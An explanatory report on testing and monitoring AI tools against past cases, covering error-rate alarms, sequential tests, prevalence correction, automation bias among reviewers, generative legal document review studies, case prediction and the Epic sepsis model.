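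The example is extreme, and Douglas Forrest, who wrote the article, advises plaintiffs' lawyers, who benefit from stricter checks on the other side. But the problem also occurs in real reviews. ACEDS reports a 2024 study by Grossman and four colleagues in which the elusion-based method overstated recall by 16 to 36 percentage points in five comparisons. In one, it gave 91% where the three-part method gave 55%. Grossman was testing her own method against a competitor's, so a result from somebody else is useful. In June 2026, the law firm Redgrave reported on a review in which the software's elusion sample implied 100% recall. When an expert blindly labelled a random sample of the whole collection, the estimate was 64%. Cameron's *Gen AI TAR* describes a collection of 45,004 documents and a review team of 24 people. The software had discarded nothing relevant in the sample, so reviewers had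 wrongly marked the missing documents.

The council's equivalent of the middle pile is the letters the tool flagged and a caseworker dismissed. Unless someone samples these letters, the council will know the tool's recall but not how many complaints the whole process catches.

The Broiler Chicken order treats recall of around 70% to 80% as consistent with an adequate review, but doesn't treat any figure as decisive. The content of the missed documents also matters, since missing one crucial email can matter far more than missing duplicates or marginal documents. The New York Law Journal argues that a company reporting its own misconduct to prosecutors should aim higher than 75%, because it can't excuse a missed key document by saying that the search was proportionate. The same reasoning largely applies to a council looking for gas leaks.

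### How fast an alarm catches a change

Suppose the tool's error rate in the backtest was 4%, and the council now checks 100 random files a week. The council has to decide how many errors in a week should set off an alarm.

| Alarm at | Chance of a false alarm in a week (error rate still 4%) | Chance of catching a rise to 8% in a week |
|---|---|---|
| 8 errors | 4.8% | 55% |
| 9 errors | 1.9% | 41% |
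| 10 errors | 0.7% | 28% |

With the alarm set at nine errors, the council can expect about one false alarm a year. If the error rate doubles to 8%, the alarm goes off after two and a half weeks on average, and there is a 12% chance that it stays silent for four weeks.

Pooling four weeks of checks makes the alarm more reliable, but nobody reacts until the four weeks are over. If the council waits until it has 400 checks and sets the alarm at 25 errors, the chance of a false alarm is 2% every four weeks instead of 2% every week, and the alarm catches a rise in the error rate to 8% about 92% of the time.

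An alarm based on all errors is poor at detecting a rise in missed complaints. Suppose 10% of letters contain a complaint and the tool's recall falls from 90% to 70%. Missed complaints triple, from one in 100 files to three. If the number of false alarms stays the same, the overall error rate rises from 4% to 6%, and nine or more errors occur in only 15% of weeks. The council should therefore count misses separately, with extra checks on the set-aside pile. Even then, it may need several months of checks to see a trend.

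#### Watching the incoming files

Software can also monitor the incoming files for changes without any human labels. This costs little, but some common methods give far too many false alarms. In *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, Singh (2026) simulated 30 days of monitoring on census records in which nothing had changed. The population stability index, which is popular with banks, gave false alarms on all 30 days with 50 records a day, on 12 days with 150, and on between one and two days with 200. Another standard method, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, gave fewer than one false alarm in 30 days at every batch size, and caught up to 90% of the days on which Singh had shifted the ages in the data. A third method, maximum mean discrepancy, hardly ever gave a false alarm but also missed nearly all the changes.

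Singh also concludes that a stricter threshold reduces false alarms, although the paper's detailed counts are the same with and without it. Whichever method the council uses, an alarm shows only that the letters have changed. The tool may still handle the new letters well, so the sensible response is to check more of them.

### Tests that allow constant checking

Ordinary significance tests are designed for a single look at the data. Someone who repeats one every day at the 5% level will almost certainly get a false alarm within a year, as *When Your Model Stops Working* (2026) points out. *Who Drifted* (2026) measured the effect in simulated monitoring of AI evaluations. Among runs where nothing changed, a standard test repeated after every observation raised a false alarm in 67% on one dataset and 75% on another. In some of the runs that did contain a change, the alarm went off before the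 change happened.

Sequential tests solve this problem by limiting the chance of ever raising a false alarm, however often anyone looks. One simple version works like a bet that the tool has got worse. The council starts with a score of 1 and updates it after every checked file:

- If the tool was wrong, multiply the score by 0.08 ÷ 0.04, or 2.
- If the tool was right, multiply it by 0.92 ÷ 0.96, or about 0.958.

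If the error rate is still 4%, the average multiplier is 0.04 × 2 + 0.96 × 0.958, which rounds to 1, so the bet makes no money on average. The score then has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20, by a theorem of the mathematician Jean Ville. The council can therefore check the score after every file and raise the alarm at 20, with at most a 5% chance of a false alarm however long the test runs.

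If the error rate is 8% from the start, the score reaches 20 after roughly 200 files, or two weeks. The test detects a later change more slowly, because the score would typically shrink to about two millionths during ten good weeks and need about eight extra weeks to recover. One remedy is to start a new test every month and raise the alarm level to 240. The twelve tests started in a year then together have at most a 5% chance of a false alarm, and a test that starts around the time of the change takes about 340 files to detect it.

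The software that Merad and colleagues describe uses a related method called a confidence sequence, a series of ranges, one for each weekly batch, calculated so that all of them are likely to be right at once. The software raises the alarm when the bottom of the range for the error rate rises above a limit the organisation fixed in advance. The guarantee is approximate and holds only if each batch has enough human labels.

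Setting the limit before seeing the results helps prevent extra false alarms. In a simulation in *Certified Adaptive Refresh* (2026), a monitor designed to give false alarms at most 5% of the time gave them 15% of the time when its limit was set after the results were in.

### Correcting totals with a small checked sample

The council may also want to know how many of its letters contain a complaint, perhaps to decide how many inspectors to hire. The share that the tool flags is a biased answer, since it includes false alarms and leaves out misses. If the council knows the tool's error rates, it can correct the figure with a formula that Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978:

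true share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) ÷ (recall + specificity − 1)

If the tool flags 14% of letters, with a recall of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95, the share that should have been flagged is (0.14 + 0.95 − 1) ÷ (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.09 ÷ 0.85, or about 10.6%.

The recall and specificity are also estimates, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives an interval that allows for this. If the council measured them on 200 letters with a complaint and 200 without, the interval for the true share is about 7% to 13%, however many letters the tool reads. Nearly all of that uncertainty comes from specificity, because most letters are harmless and a small error in the false alarm rate applies to every harmless letter. The council would have got a narrower interval by labelling more harmless letters and fewer complaints.

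#### When the error rates shift

The formula gives a wrong estimate if the tool's error rates have changed since the council measured them. Suppose specificity falls from 0.95 to 0.90 after the council redesigns its letter form, while the true share of complaints stays at 10.6%. The tool now flags 18.5% of letters. The council puts this into the formula with the old specificity and gets 15.8%, so the share of complaints wrongly appears to have risen by about half.

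Researchers often have to assume that error rates measured on one set of cases also hold for another. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used the formula to estimate how often reviewers of scientific papers make similar points. The researchers measured a language model's error rates on 164 labelled pairs of comments and applied them to 65,704 pairs. None of the labelled pairs consisted of two human comments, so the researchers had to assume that the rates held for such pairs too, which they call a "plausible but untested assumption".

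Comparisons between groups are especially risky. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had language models grade two other models' answers to biology questions. The formula divides by recall + specificity − 1, which was between 0.09 and 0.18 for one model's answers and between 0.38 and 0.53 for the other's, depending on the grader. The smaller this number, the more the formula magnifies any mistake in the error rates. In one comparison, using the same grader error rates for both models gave a confident result in the wrong direction. A council comparing two landlords should measure the tool's error rates on each landlord's letters separately.

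The formula also fails completely if the tool flags nothing. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied an AI agent that takes coffee orders. Its automatic quality gate passed all 100 conversations in one batch, so the flagged share was zero, but human reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects in the same batch. This happened partly because the gate reacted only to crashes and a few fixed rules. It was not set up to use a language model's notes about suspected bugs, of which there were 125 in a larger set of 220 conversations. The study comes from the agent's own developer and covers one product, but it is still a good reason to test any alarm on a few known failures before treating a lack of alerts as evidence that the tool is working well.

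#### Prediction-powered inference

A newer method uses fresh labels instead of old error rates. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, start with the tool's figure for all the files and correct it by the average error in a small random sample of the same files:

true share = flagged share of all files + (complaints in the sample − flags in the sample) ÷ sample size

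Suppose the council has people label 400 of this month's letters. They find 42 complaints, and the tool flagged 56. The correction is −14 ÷ 400, or −3.5 percentage points, which lowers the estimate from 14% to 10.5%. The 95% interval runs from about 8.2% to 12.8%. The 400 human labels alone would give the same estimate with an interval of 7.5% to 13.5%. Getting the narrower interval without the tool would take about 700 labels.

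The method makes no assumptions about the tool's accuracy, so a bad tool widens the interval but doesn't invalidate it. The labelled letters must be a random sample of the letters the council is counting, and the next table shows why the labels must be fresh. Both old-label columns use the council's original figures of 14% flagged and 10.6% true.

| Change since the old labels | True share | Flagged share | Rogan-Gladen, old error rates | Prediction-powered, old labels | Prediction-powered, fresh labels (on average) |
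|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complaints become more common | 30% | 30.5% | 30% | 27.1% | 30% |
| Specificity falls to 0.90 | 10.6% | 18.5% | 15.8% | 15.1% | 10.6% |

Lee and colleagues prefer Rogan-Gladen because it still works when prevalence changes, provided that the error rates do not. In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026), Chen, Lu and colleagues proved that prediction-powered inference gives the more precise estimate in large samples when both methods use labels from the same population. Prediction-powered inference is the clear choice for a council that already does weekly spot checks, because the council has fresh labels anyway and can't be sure that its old error rates still hold.

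### Reviewers who follow the tool

Every calculation so far depends on reviewers noticing the tool's mistakes. A randomised trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, shows how easily reviewers can miss them. According to Beger, in *The Question Your Validation Can't Answer*, the trial ran in Pakistan from June to August 2025 and appeared in NEJM AI in May 2026. All 44 doctors in the trial had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to judge its output critically.

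Each doctor worked through six invented cases in 75 minutes and could consult diagnostic advice from ChatGPT-4o. Half the doctors got the advice unaltered. For the other half, the researchers had planted errors in the advice on three of the six cases. Three other doctors, who didn't know which group a participant was in, scored the answers.

| | Unaltered advice | Advice with planted errors | Adjusted difference (95% interval) |
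|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| Correct top diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of participants used the advice, though they didn't have to. The table's averages include the three cases with sound advice, so if both groups did equally well on those, the fall on the other three was about twice as large as the averages show. The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether bad advice was worse than none. The advice was also wrong in half the cases, far more often than it should be in real use, which could make doctors more suspicious than usual or mislead them more often.

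Experience only partly protects people from accepting an AI tool's wrong answers. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers, and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. A review of medical education, *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, reports that people defer more when an answer is hard to check, and that adding explanations to the output does not reliably help.

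An alarm can fail when reviewers defer to the tool. If the tool's error rate has doubled to 8%, but reviewers see its answers and accept half of the wrong ones, they will record an error rate of 4%, and the nine-error alarm will go off in 2% of weeks instead of 41%. For the same reason, requiring a person to approve every decision is weak protection unless somebody measures how many errors that person catches. The council can measure this by showing caseworkers the tool's output on archived letters, with a few planted mistakes.

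### When to pause, retest or go back to human review

The council should agree its responses before the tool goes live.

| Trigger | Response |
|---|---|
| A weekly alarm | Check a second random sample within days |
| The second sample confirms the alarm, or a sequential test reaches its limit | Pause the tool |
| A missed gas leak, or another error from an agreed list | Pause the tool for that type of file until somebody finds the cause |
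| A new model version, prompt or search index | Run a new backtest before the change goes live |
| A new rule, form or type of letter | Add spot checks at once, and run a new backtest on recent files |
| Important complaints in the set-aside sample | Have people review the set-aside files |

One weekly alarm does not justify a pause. If the error rate is 8% in one week out of fifty and 4% in the rest, about seven in ten alarms triggered at nine errors will be false. During a pause, staff decide every case themselves. The tool can keep running in the background so the council can see whether a repair has worked.

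An experiment in *Certified Adaptive Refresh* shows the risk of skipping the test after a model change. Researchers replaced the language model in a system that was meant to miss no more than 10% of correct answers. The miss rate rose to 16.4% when they kept the old model's settings, but was 9.9% when they worked out new settings on fresh data.

Full human review is expensive, so the council should limit it to files the fault could have affected. If the error rate rose three weeks before the alarm, staff need to review at least those three weeks of letters, starting with the ones the tool set aside, because nobody has read them. Similarly, the Broiler Chicken order requires a party to continue its review if the samples suggest that a substantial number of important, non-duplicate documents are still missing, and then to repeat the validation as needed.

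## Legal document review and case prediction

Law offices and courts keep research memos, decided cases and sets of documents that lawyers have already sorted, and a backtest can use any of them. Sorted documents are the most plentiful, but many different people labelled them quickly, and the Verizon re-review showed how inconsistent such labels can be. Grossman (2011) presented further evidence that having people read every document does not produce a gold standard. A research memo records one lawyer's view of one client's problem under the law at the time. A decided case has a known outcome, although the judge may have got it wrong.

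Testers sometimes use earlier reviewers' labels without rechecking them. HaystackID's *Tuning GenAI Based Systems to Enhance Doc Review* (2025) describes a test of a generative tool on about 30,000 documents from a collection of about 120,000 that the company's own team had reviewed. The company acknowledged that human review is imperfect but treated the existing labels as correct, so its scores measure agreement with the earlier reviewers.

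### A finished review, tested again

*Prompting Change with GenAI in Large-Scale Document Review* (Keeling, Mangum and colleagues, 2026) reports a more careful test. The researchers work at Redgrave, a law firm that specialises in managing electronic documents. With a corporate client and a document review vendor, they picked a closed matter in which the client had answered a regulator's subpoena. They used it to test aiR for Review, a product of the software company Relativity that scores each document for relevance to a description lawyers write in ordinary language. At the time, the tool ran on a May 2024 version of GPT-4o, so the results are weak evidence of what current models can do.

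The team first removed about 6% of the documents because they had no readable text, or too little or too much of it. They then drew a sample of 1,600 emails, attachments and similar files from the rest, stratified by document type and by the employee who had held them. They based the tool's instructions on those the original lawyers had used, and tested the new instructions on batches of 50 documents. The tool relied too heavily on certain industry terms, so the team revised the instructions after each of the first two batches.

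Two lawyers who had led the original review reread all 1,600 documents to supply the reference answers. A document was "responsive" if the subpoena covered it.

| Tool's verdict | Documents | Responsive, according to the two lawyers |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant | 554 | 469 |
| Borderline | 368 | 69 |
| Not relevant | 600 | 10 |
| Junk | 62 | 2 |
| Error | 16 | 9 |
| Total | 1,600 | 559 |

If only "relevant" verdicts count as positive, recall is 83.9% (469 of 559) and precision is 84.7% (469 of 554). An extract released before publication gave a recall of 89% and a precision of 85%, but the lower recall in the final article supersedes the earlier figure.

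Counting the borderline documents as relevant raises recall to 96.2% and cuts precision to 58.4%, close to the 96% recall and 60% precision that Eugene Yang and colleagues reported in 2024 for another system. A firm could instead have people read the 368 borderline documents, which make up 23% of the collection. If they judged every one correctly, recall would still be 96% and precision would be about 86%.

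The reference answers are better than the original labels, but they have weaknesses. The two lawyers split the documents between them, so we don't know how often they would have agreed. The researchers told them not to defer to the tool's predictions or the old labels, which is a weaker safeguard than hiding both. The same two lawyers had also settled disagreements while the team adjusted the instructions, so the tool was already tuned to their reading of the subpoena. Keeling and colleagues conclude that the tool found responsive documents about as well as the original lawyers and raised fewer false alarms, but they don't give those lawyers' recall or precision, so readers can't check this.

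### Why issue coding went worse

Lawyers also tag documents by issue, such as by which of the subpoena's requests a document answers. Reference tags for these issues are harder to get. EDRM's *Case Study* (2025) describes a review with nine interrelated issues. The team expected the review to take a lot of senior lawyers' time and expected to have trouble assembling reviewers quickly.

Keeling and colleagues ran the tool on the ten most common tags. It disagreed with the original reviewers about at least one tag on 380 of the 1,600 documents. The two senior lawyers sided entirely with the tool on 167 of these and entirely with the reviewers on 126. On the other 87, each side was right about some tags. The article gives detailed counts for three issues:

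| | Issue 1 | Issue 3 | Issue 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents the tool tagged | 93 | 100 | 50 |
| Correct tags, after the recheck | 17 | 64 | 50 |
| Documents the tool missed, after the recheck | 0 | 8 | 11 |
| Precision | 18% | 64% | 100% |
| Recall against the rechecked tags | 100% | 89% | 82% |
| Recall against the original tags | 56% | 58% | 47% |

The percentages in this table are calculated from the article's counts. The article's printed percentages for issues 3 and 8 don't match those counts, and its recall and precision for issue 3 appear to be swapped.

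The last two rows show how much the choice of reference can change a score. On issue 8, the reviewers had tagged 101 documents, and the recheck upheld only 58 of those tags. A backtest against the archived tags would have counted dozens of documents as misses even though they didn't belong under that issue. The rechecked figures probably score the tool too high, because the lawyers looked only at disagreements.

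The tool had particular trouble with anything outside the plain text. Issue 1 covered only the year 2023, but the tool could not see the documents' dates and tagged documents from other years. Issue 5 mostly concerned spreadsheets and charts, and the tool found 13 of the 57 documents that reviewers had tagged for it. A rule or a date filter may handle such issues better. Ahmadia, Reff and colleagues cite a similar result from another test in *Artificial Intelligence in Document Review*, where generative review did well on nuanced content and less well on issues that depended on a date or on several conditions.

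The tool did so badly on the client's "workpapers", a type of document specific to the client's industry, that the team stopped after tagging 50 of a planned 200. Human reviewers had seen each workpaper with a cover page that explained it, while the tool received the cover page and workpaper as separate documents. It also couldn't follow links to supporting files or detect whether a box was ticked. The 83.9% recall therefore applies to ordinary office documents with usable text, and a firm with many scanned forms should expect lower recall.

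### The opioid archive study

Unlike the first study, Redgrave's working paper *Generative AI for Complex Document Review*, published in June 2026, also tested an older kind of software on the same documents. This software, called technology-assisted review (TAR), learns from lawyers' decisions which documents are likely to be relevant. Redgrave used a version called active learning, in which the software keeps learning as people review the documents it suggests.

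Keeling reports in *Results Are In* that both methods sorted about 45,000 documents from a public archive on the opioid maker Mallinckrodt. To count as responsive, a document had to contain evidence that the company was complying with federal requirements, violating them or recklessly disregarding them. Merely mentioning opioids or sales was not enough. An expert then labelled a random sample without seeing the tool's scores or explanations. Cameron reports that the sample contained 1,000 documents and that the expert marked 73 as responsive.

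| | Generative review | Active learning with 24 reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 88% | 64% |
| Precision | 29% | 39% |
| Elusion rate | 1% | 3% |
| Working time | 18 hours | 1,123 hours |

Based on the recall figures, generative review found about 64 of the 73 responsive documents and active learning found about 47. The 95% Wilson intervals for recall are 78% to 93% for generative review and 53% to 74% for active learning. The intervals don't overlap, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance, but its size is uncertain.

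Precision fell from 85% in the first study to 29% in the second, mostly because only 7% of the second sample was responsive, compared with 35% of the first. If the tool had kept its recall and specificity from the first study, its precision on the opioid documents would have been about 45%. The harder question in the second study may explain the rest of the drop.

The saving in hours would be smaller if lawyers read the documents the tool flags. Judging from the figures, generative review flagged roughly 10,000 of the 45,000 documents, and active learning flagged about 5,400. Reading 10,000 documents at an assumed 50 an hour would add about 200 hours to the 18, for a total of about 218 hours, still far below 1,123.

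Contamination is a smaller worry here than the source of the documents might suggest, because the expert's labels were new. UCSF's *Opioid Industry Archive Releases 1.4M Documents from Leading Opioid Maker* (2022) announced the Mallinckrodt collection, with searchable full text, in May 2022, so a language model may well have read some of the documents in training and could have known the company's history. But it couldn't have memorised which documents this expert would mark.

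### The dispute over the measurements

Cameron's main objection is that the whole comparison depends on one person's judgment. After the blind labelling, the expert looked again at 151 documents that he had marked not responsive and the tool had flagged, this time with access to the tool's reasoning. He changed ten to responsive and six to borderline. If the ten changes were right, he had missed at least ten of 83 responsive documents, or 12%, about the same share as the tool missed.

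Keeling presents the ten documents as a benefit of combining people with AI. Cameron replies that nobody knows whether the expert corrected real mistakes or was merely persuaded by the tool's explanations, because no second expert checked the changes. The recheck also left out documents that the expert had marked responsive and the tool had rejected. Keeling's 88% is the safer number because it comes from the blind labels, which were made before the recheck. To find out whether the explanations help or mislead, researchers would have to show experts both good and bad explanations and have someone else judge the resulting decisions.

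People also disagree about what the 64% measures. The active learning team's own check had implied 100% recall, because it sampled only the documents the software had set aside. In active learning, a reviewer who wrongly rejects a document also trains the software to treat similar documents as irrelevant. The reviewers' mistakes are therefore part of the method in practice, even if the algorithm works well. Lewis, Gray and colleagues (2023) had already described the confusion over what counts as a "prediction" in this kind of review. This confusion has led to many competing recall formulas and sometimes to logically impossible results.

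According to Cameron, the working paper's authors accept that 64% reflects one team and one set-up. A better-run review might have done better. Cimplifi, the review company that supplied the team, describes the work in *Supporting a Data Driven Look at AI Accuracy in Document Review* (2026) as a baseline, to which it would normally add quality control and expert oversight. However, its reviewers did not know that they were in a study, so they had no reason to work differently from usual. Cameron seems right to conclude that the study shows that generative AI can beat one traditional workflow at yes-or-no labelling, but not that it beats TAR in general.

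At a panel discussion of the study, Jeremy Pickens of the legal services company Elevate argued that whether a result is defensible depends more on sampling and validation than on the choice of technology (Elevate, 2026). The study supports this, since changing the sample moved the same team's recall from 100% to 64%, a bigger difference than the one between the two technologies.

### What Schulte v. LinkedIn decided

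In 2026, a federal court in California considered how much validation a party must show its opponent. In *Schulte v. LinkedIn Corp.*, a proposed antitrust class action, LinkedIn planned to narrow its collection with 25 search strings and then use aiR for Review to decide which documents to hand over. The plaintiffs asked the court to make LinkedIn run the tool on all the files of 19 employees. They also wanted more validation figures, including elusion estimates and the number of reviewers.

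Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler refused both requests on 30 June 2026. Arnold & Porter's *Court Declines to Give Generative AI Review Special Scrutiny* (2026) explains the reasoning. The parties' agreement on electronic documents required LinkedIn to disclose any use of TAR, and the judge treated generative review as a form of TAR, so LinkedIn's existing disclosures were enough. Courts are also reluctant to order "discovery on discovery", an inquiry into how the other side searched, unless a party identifies a specific deficiency, and the plaintiffs had pointed only to the size of the collection. They also had not shown that the search strings were too narrow, although the judge told the two sides to discuss them.

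The ruling concerns what one party had to disclose under one agreement, and other courts may take a different view. The court did not find that LinkedIn's review was accurate or that validation is unnecessary. The ruling also leaves plaintiffs in an awkward position, because they must show a deficiency before they can get an elusion estimate, which is one of the best ways to discover a deficiency. They would have to find one some other way, for example by noticing that an email they already hold is missing from the documents handed over.

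If reviewers filter documents by search string before running the tool, the tool's recall also covers only the documents that pass the filter. If the strings keep 80% of the relevant documents and the tool finds 84% of those, the whole process finds only 67% of the relevant documents. Ahmadia and colleagues therefore recommend drawing one random sample from the entire collection when a review combines several methods.

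#### Do the old methods fit the new tools?

Arnold & Porter welcomes the ruling and describes generative AI as another engine in the same process. Others see a bigger difference. A few months before the ruling, McQuillen and McCann (2026) wrote in *AI and the evolution of document review and production* that courts had not yet developed standards for judging generative review. They recommended active learning where a court or regulator must approve the method. Keeling and colleagues argue that questions about generative tools "cannot be answered simply by analogy to TAR", because these tools work from a written description instead of many labelled examples and can explain their decisions.

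Yes-or-no labels from a generative tool can be tested in the same way as those from technology-assisted review (TAR), by comparing a random sample of them with an expert's answers. But years of evidence that TAR works can't show that generative tools do, so new studies are needed.

For generative review, Ahmadia and colleagues recommend testing the instructions on a random sample before the full run, then testing the finished review. They warn that the tool's explanations may not reflect how it reached its answer and may make reviewers trust it too much.

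They suggest that a sample of about 1,000 documents is typically enough if relevant documents aren't too rare. But the opioid sample was that size and still left recall uncertain by about eight points either way for one method and 11 for the other. They also suggest that reviewers label the sample blind, then re-examine the conflicts with both answers visible and log any changes. This practice, called discrepant resolution, favours the tool, so a firm that uses it should also report the score from the blind labels.

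The analogy with technology-assisted review (TAR) does not hold when the tool writes text, such as a chronology, because there is no list of correct labels to check it against. Cameron points out that the opioid study did not test any summaries, chronologies or case narratives, although lawyers already rely on such outputs.

### Why research questions are harder to score

Legal research tools are also hard to test against archived memos, because a legal question can have more than one good answer. Suppose a council asks whether it must rehouse a tenant while it repairs a collapsed ceiling. One memo might rely on the tenancy agreement and another on a statute. They could cite different cases and both be sound. The archived memo might also be out of date, or its author might have been arguing the client's side. Scoring a tool by how closely its answer resembles that memo would penalise a better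 answer.

Relativity, which sells an AI assistant as well as its review tool, argues that precision and recall do not suit assistants that answer questions. It instead checks whether answers misrepresent a document, assert something the record doesn't cover, or cite a source that doesn't support the claim. Relativity has an interest in choosing its own measures, but these checks are sensible. However, they don't catch omissions, such as when an answer cites three real cases accurately but misses the later ruling that overturned them.

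Checking that cited cases exist is easy, but lawyers have still failed to do it. Matthewman (2026), in *The Coming Use and Misuse of Artificial Intelligence in the Courtroom*, describes courts struggling with filings that contain invented cases. Florida recently changed its rules so that anyone who signs a filing vouches that its authorities exist and its citations are accurate. Cameron cites Maura Grossman's point that even an accurate citation shows only that the tool used the right document, not that it interpreted the document correctly.

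A law office can still use its old questions if it prepares new answers. Before anyone runs the tool, two lawyers could separately list the points and authorities that any acceptable answer must cover. They should base their answers on the law as of a stated date, and the tool should search a database from the same date. Reviewers can then count missing points, false statements and citations that don't support the text. They should report these counts separately, since a missing point may take another hour of research to fix, while a false statement could be presented in court.

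### The right to run the test

A buyer can't test a tool on past cases if the contract forbids testing. Ho, Martin and Tagal (2026), in *The Law of Evaluation*, describe a prominent law school that nearly signed a license for a new generative AI platform under terms that prohibited any "test or review" of the system. The school had experts in AI governance and a standing committee on AI. The company removed the restriction after last-minute negotiations. Ho and colleagues suggest that it may have been standard wording in the company's contracts, in which case other customers have probably seen it too.

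Guidance from the White House budget office requires US federal agencies to make sure their contracts let them test AI used in public-facing or high-stakes work. Private buyers have to negotiate for this themselves, preferably before signing, when they have the most leverage.

The contract should also allow the buyer to publish the results, with the product's name and version. Much of the evidence on document review comes from suppliers. Keeling's account of the opioid study, for instance, appeared on the website of Relativity, which sells both of the tools compared. If customers may test but not publish, favourable results will reach other buyers more often than unfavourable ones. A law firm has another reason to insist on this right, because a judge may ask how it validated its review, and it should not need the supplier's permission to answer.

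### Agreement with past rulings

Case prediction seems easier to score than document review because every decided case has a recorded result. If a lawyer wants to know how a court is likely to rule, the past ruling is the right reference answer, provided the input doesn't reveal it. Input text taken from judgments often does. If a court or agency wants help deciding cases correctly, agreement with past rulings is much weaker evidence that the tool works.

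In the American disability benefits system, about 1,500 administrative law judges hear appeals from people whose claims the Social Security Administration has refused. Glaze, Ho and colleagues (2022) report in *Artificial Intelligence for Adjudication* that there are wide and long-standing disparities between these judges, which an early study attributed to subjective factors. The accuracy of their decisions is hard to verify, partly because many policies are open to interpretation. Judges and staff under time pressure also take shortcuts, which sometimes lead to the wrong result.

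Suppose two judges hear equal numbers of similar claims, and one grants 70% while the other grants 40%. A tool that always predicts "granted" is right 55% of the time. A tool given only the judge's name, with no information about the claimants' health, is right 65% of the time if it predicts each judge's more common ruling. Now suppose that 55% of the claimants in each group really qualify. A tool that decided every claim correctly would disagree with each judge in at least 15% of cases, so it could match at most 85% of past rulings, while a tool that copied the judges' habits could match more.

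Knowing the judge's habits is useful to a claimant's lawyer, but an agency tool that reproduces those habits would make the disparities between judges permanent. A tool can get a high agreement score by learning either the law or the judges' habits, so the agency should at least check whether the tool's answer changes when only the judge's name does.

The Social Security Administration built a tool that checks draft decisions for about 30 kinds of quality problem. Its appeals staff had already defined a good decision as one that is factually accurate, procedurally adequate, supported by the record and consistent with policy. They had also recorded why they and the federal courts sent cases back. Those records are a better reference for a backtest than the original rulings because the tester can check whether the tool would have caught the specific defect a later reviewer found. Glaze and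 colleagues note that reviewers vary in their judgments too, and the records are incomplete because faulty decisions may remain unmarked if the claimant never appealed.

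## Medical diagnosis and risk prediction

Doctors can often confirm the right answer to a case in a way that lawyers can't. A pathologist can check a tissue sample for cancer, and a hospital can see whether a patient it sent home comes back ill. But hospitals get these answers for only some patients, and even a definition of illness that a computer applies to every record may depend on what the doctors did. That dependence was part of what went wrong with a sepsis alarm in use at hundreds of American hospitals.

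### How a retrospective clinical test works

Researchers run the tool on all the archived scans or records from a fixed period, or on a random sample of them. The usual reference answers have different weaknesses:

| Reference answer | Strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Pathology | Confirms the disease directly | Missing for patients whom nobody biopsied, which causes verification bias |
| Follow-up | Covers patients who looked healthy | Takes months or years, and treatment can change the outcome |
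| Expert panel | Can cover every case | Experts disagree, and the record may be incomplete |
| Original scan report | Cheap and already on file | The radiologist may have missed something or seen the tool's output |
| Rule based on codes, tests and prescriptions | Works on hundreds of thousands of records | Misses illness that nobody noticed or treated |

Researchers should finalize the tool's settings before testing it on past cases. If the tool updates a risk score throughout a hospital stay, they also need a rule for which scores count, because a warning that arrives after the doctor has started treatment is useless.

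Tests on past cases should count how often the tool fails to give an answer. Flanders and colleagues did not record how many head scans their brain bleed detector failed to read, so a hospital can't tell from their results how often it would get no answer.

### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, a large supplier of hospital record software, released a model that calculates each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83.

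Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital in 2018 and 2019 and got 0.63. Their counts, with an alert at a score of 6 or higher, give this table:

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
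| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model missed 67% of the sepsis cases, and only 12% of its alerts were correct. Many of the correct alerts were of little use because the doctors had already started antibiotics in time. Only 183 alerts, about one in 38, were for sepsis patients who had not received timely antibiotics.

#### Why the figures differed

In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explained the gap between the tool's claimed and measured accuracy. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which vary between hospitals and departments. It had also dated the start of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or lab work. The Michigan team used a definition closer to that of American health agencies and excluded scores the tool gave after a clinician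 had intervened.

The original model also used antibiotic orders as an input, so its score can rise because a doctor already suspects sepsis and has ordered antibiotics. A test that counts the higher score gives the model credit for the doctor's diagnosis. A biopsy order in a cancer file causes the same kind of leak.

Singh said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, since the two sides had defined the onset and timing of sepsis differently. That seems fair about the calculations, but hospitals buy sepsis alarms to find patients whom their doctors have overlooked, and Epic's figures did not measure how well its alarm did this.

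#### What changed in the second version

The 2021 result applies to the original version of Epic's model, which some hospitals have since replaced. Epic released a second version in 2022, with a different type of model that each hospital can adjust using its own past records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports that 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version by August 2025, while more than 100 organisations still used the original.

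Researchers tested the new version of the sepsis model on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. To compare the health systems, they set the model's alert threshold in each one so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold score | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
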